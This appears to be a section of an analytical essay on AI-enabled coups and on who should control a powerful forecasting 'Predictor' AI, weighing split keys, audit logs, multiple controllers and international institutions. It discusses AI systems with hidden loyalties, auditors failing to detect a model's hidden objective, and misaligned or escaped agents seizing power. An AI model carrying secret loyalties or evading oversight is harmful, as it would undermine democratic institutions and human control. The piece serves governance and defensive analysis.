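Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. The three risk factors are:

- **Singular loyalty.** AI systems openly obey one leader, for instance because a head of state insists that military robots follow the commander-in-chief.
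- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve an institution but really serve somebody else. An executive could have one generation of AI build the same hidden loyalty into the next, until it reached the army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons research.

Limiting spillover increases the risk of exclusive access more directly than it increases any other risk. Davidson and colleagues expect access to become concentrated both across projects and within them. Rising costs, self-improving AI or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading projects. Within a project, AI could replace the researchers who now need access to the best models, and senior leaders could demand unrestricted use for themselves.

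Exclusive access also makes the other two risks worse. Outside auditors with weaker AI may be unable to find a secret loyalty, and a leader with a superhuman adviser could ask how to get loyal systems into the army. Planning a coup also involves working out who would support it, and a Predictor could help directly by giving the probability that certain drones would obey an order to surround parliament. The release check should block that answer, but only if the controller has listed coups among the harms and leaves the check on.

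Whoever controls the Predictor could use it to design a loyal AI workforce. This is a bigger danger than the Predictor itself acting as one, because the Predictor has no goals. But an honest Predictor could also help prevent coups if auditors could ask it whether a military system had a hidden loyalty.

This argument concerns AI far more capable than today's, and the historical evidence for it is limited. Davidson and colleagues point out that a small force can be enough for a coup if other forces don't intervene. Only 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, for example. They also note that mature democracies rarely experience even an attempted coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to be. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI would replace the people who now refuse to take part.

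Under the proposed safeguards, AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help insert secret loyalties. To enforce these rules, developers should audit their models, log how people use them and build security that even senior executives can't get around. A team should also try to break all these protections under realistic conditions. Governments should avoid merging AI development into one project unless necessary to reduce other risks. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expect this to be harder if the safeguards are already in place and don't slow people down much.

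They also recommend sharing AI capabilities with several independent groups, some more widely than others. AI that is good at strategy and forecasting should usually be widely available, and AI that is good at AI research should be available at least to employees and auditors. A Predictor would be good at both, so this advice implies different access rules for different questions. For example, members of parliament from every party might be able to ask for political forecasts, while only safety researchers and auditors could ask about agent designs.

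### Bengio's case for shared control

Bengio thinks a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than loss of control over AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he now sees a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control, but that no technical method can stop people from using safe AI to dominate others.

Bengio proposes that a coalition of countries fund and govern the most advanced AI, so that no single company or government has the final say. He calls AI safety a global public good because no country can solve the problem alone. In the simplest treaty, countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. They would need ways to verify that others were keeping these promises, and Bengio wants governments to fund more research on this. He also suggests that middle powers such as Canada could gain influence by developing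 a safer kind of AI that the leading countries want.

Rob Wiblin objected that 10 or 20 governments could join forces to oppress everyone else, or their leaders could oppress their own people, whereas a company at least doesn't have an army yet. Bengio replied that the coalition should begin with democracies that agree on a clear mission and later grow to include the whole world. He doesn't claim this is guaranteed to work, but he thinks one bad government would do less damage if ten governments made decisions together.

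Bengio's earlier plan, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), gave governments a smaller role. He proposed a network of independent non-profit laboratories that would develop AI to defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money, and a multilateral organisation would coordinate the laboratories and set their safety standards. The rules would forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, or one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of similar strength.

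This plan already addresses spillover. The laboratories would share their progress with each other, including advances in AI capability, but wouldn't publish those advances. They would release safe and useful applications, such as new medical tools, and probably share some safety methods with every country. Bengio also warned that restricting dangerous AI to a few laboratories could give the people who run them too much power, so he paid close attention to how the laboratories would be governed.

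The members would still have to agree on which discoveries to release, and a thief could choose the laboratory with the weakest security.

### Who would control LawZero's Predictor

LawZero meets part of Bengio's 2023 standard because it is a non-profit with no investors to demand growth. In January 2026, LawZero (2026) announced seven appointments to its board of directors and Global Advisory Council. Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. Another director is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This board can question LawZero's managers, but it doesn't give other countries or competing laboratories a vote.

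LawZero is becoming more dependent on government funding. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating for much more from several governments. The C$300 million from Canada and Germany is many times the philanthropic total. In 2023 Bengio warned that governments might use their funding to seek military, economic or political dominance, and recommended multilateral negotiations to prevent it. Funding from two governments carries less of this risk than funding from one, but it falls far short of the coalition he describes.

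Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero wants to develop products to sell and may work with companies such as Cohere to build its methods into their models. LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, says the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. A partner company with shareholders might not welcome that outcome. Whoever pays for the full-scale training run may also have more influence over the Predictor than LawZero's current board does.

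### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Several controllers | One group having the only Predictor | Theft from the least secure controller, or collusion |
| Split keys | One person secretly running forbidden queries | A group that holds enough keys |
| Logs open to outside auditors | Hidden use of the Predictor | Open abuse that nobody has the power to stop |
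| The same question rules for the controller | The controller's product teams getting better answers than competitors | Changes to the rules |
| Promises to share safe designs and benefits | Some of the fear that drives rivals to race | Breaking the promise once it becomes expensive |
| An international institution | One country making all the decisions | Members abusing power together or at home |

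With split keys, the Predictor would answer an unrestricted question only if, for example, three of five people approved it. If each of them had an independent 10% chance of approving an abusive question, the chance that at least three would approve it is about 0.9%. But if one leader can appoint and dismiss all five, their decisions aren't independent and the protection largely disappears. Parliament, a court, a university and a foreign partner would be safer key holders than five employees of the same company.

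The keys also have to protect the right system. Davidson and colleagues suggest calculating a fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and storing it in several places. If a later fingerprint doesn't match the stored one, auditors know that somebody has altered the model. This check wouldn't reveal a second, unregistered copy, so auditors also need to know where the controller's chips are and what they are running.

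Outside auditors would need to see the Predictor's training data, the definitions of harm and the controller's own queries. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team that could only query a model missed its hidden objective, while teams with the training data found it. The query logs would contain some of the most valuable design answers, so each auditor would be another possible source of spillover. To limit this spillover, the controller could show the full log entries to only a few auditors and publish a cryptographic hash of each entry, which would make it difficult to delete an embarrassing query later.

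AI companies have begun to accept outsiders of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Neither promise concerns a Predictor, but the same arrangement could let outsiders check whether a controller follows its own rules. The evaluators would also need the right to report their findings to someone with the power to act.

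If the controller follows the same question rules as everyone else, and those rules bar asking whether a design would both work and be safe, its safety researchers can't get that answer either. A more practical rule would give wider access to a separate review team but not to product managers or senior leaders. Enforcing this rule would require split keys and logs, because a leader could otherwise order the team to hand over the answers.

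Promises to share safe designs and benefits do more to weaken rivals' motives than to limit the controller's power. A competitor who expects to receive the safe design has less reason to steal it or to rush out a dangerous one. But sharing profits wouldn't prevent a coup, and a controller who makes a promise years before the Predictor works gives up little until then. A contract or treaty that specifies which designs the controller must share, and how soon, would be easier to enforce than a general commitment to benefit humanity.

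An international institution would take the longest to build. On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Such talks don't give either government control over the other's AI, but the two governments could use them to discuss how to verify a treaty, which Bengio considers one of the main obstacles. The Quebec Agreement went further during the Second World War by giving the United States, Britain and Canada a joint committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons, but those countries were already allies.

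### Less spillover means a larger lead

In the earlier model of the race, safety researchers with a Predictor finish in month 12. The rival builds a dangerous agent in month 18 if nothing leaks, and the full set of answers would save it 10 months. If the controller also starts 18 months away from such an agent, it could use all the answers to build one in month 8.

| Share of the benefit that leaks | Rival finishes in month | Safety margin in months | Controller's possible lead in months |
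|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | +6 | 10 |
| 40% | 14 | +2 | 6 |
| All | 8 | −4 | 0 |

Each month that secrecy adds to the safety margin also adds a month to the controller's possible lead. Near the end of the race, those months could matter far more than they do now. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress within four months of AI fully automating AI research.

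Sharing the answers among a few independent controllers would let them all stay ahead of careless rivals without getting ahead of each other, but it would increase the risk of theft. Suppose each controller has an independent 10% chance of trying to abuse its power and a 10% chance of losing the Predictor to a thief, and that abuse succeeds only if every controller takes part.

| Controllers | Chance of successful abuse | Chance of at least one theft |
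|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |

With these invented numbers, adding a second controller lowers the chance of abuse by 9 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by the same amount, so it is worthwhile if abuse would be worse than theft. Adding a third lowers the chance of abuse by only 0.9 points and raises the chance of theft by about 8, so abuse would have to be about nine times as bad as theft to justify it. In reality, one controller might manage to abuse the Predictor despite the others' resistance, which would strengthen the case for a third. But the largest benefit probably comes from moving from one controller to two. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues advise most strongly against giving a single actor exclusive access to a dangerous capability.

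### The case for a trusted leader

A leader that is far ahead has time to be careful. In the model, if nothing leaks, the controller can wait until month 12 for the safety work and still finish six months before the rival. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could reduce racing, invest more in safety and protect its weights better. It could also act quickly, while a coalition might spend months arguing about which questions to allow.

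The world would have to trust everyone who might later control the leader, as well as the people in charge today. If there were a 2% chance each year that someone abusive took over, the chance over ten years would be 18%. Bengio similarly argues that a political crisis could cripple the one democracy that had the best AI. Outsiders would also struggle to check a leader that was far ahead, because they would lack the expertise to audit its systems.

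Even a leader who took power might not keep it. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. That would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself.

### The case for wide diffusion

If every laboratory, parliament and university had the Predictor's answers, no small group would have an exclusive advantage. More people could find mistakes, test for secret loyalties and prepare defences. Nobody would need to rely on the controller's promises, and rivals would have no reason to steal the answers.

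The weakness of this approach is that a single careless builder could create a dangerous agent. If 50 builders each had an independent 2% chance of creating an agent that escaped human control, the chance of at least one escape would be 64%. Other builders' agents might contain an escaped agent, as Bengio hopes the laboratories in his network could do, but only if defence keeps up with attack. The controller also couldn't withdraw the answers if sharing them turned out to be a mistake.

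These objections are stronger for some answers than for others. A forecast of next year's food prices can go to everyone, because secrecy would protect very little and would give the controller an unfair advantage. Publishing instructions for building a powerful agent is much riskier. For those answers, two or three independent controllers with outside auditors look safer than a single controller or general release, provided that no one government can take over all of them.
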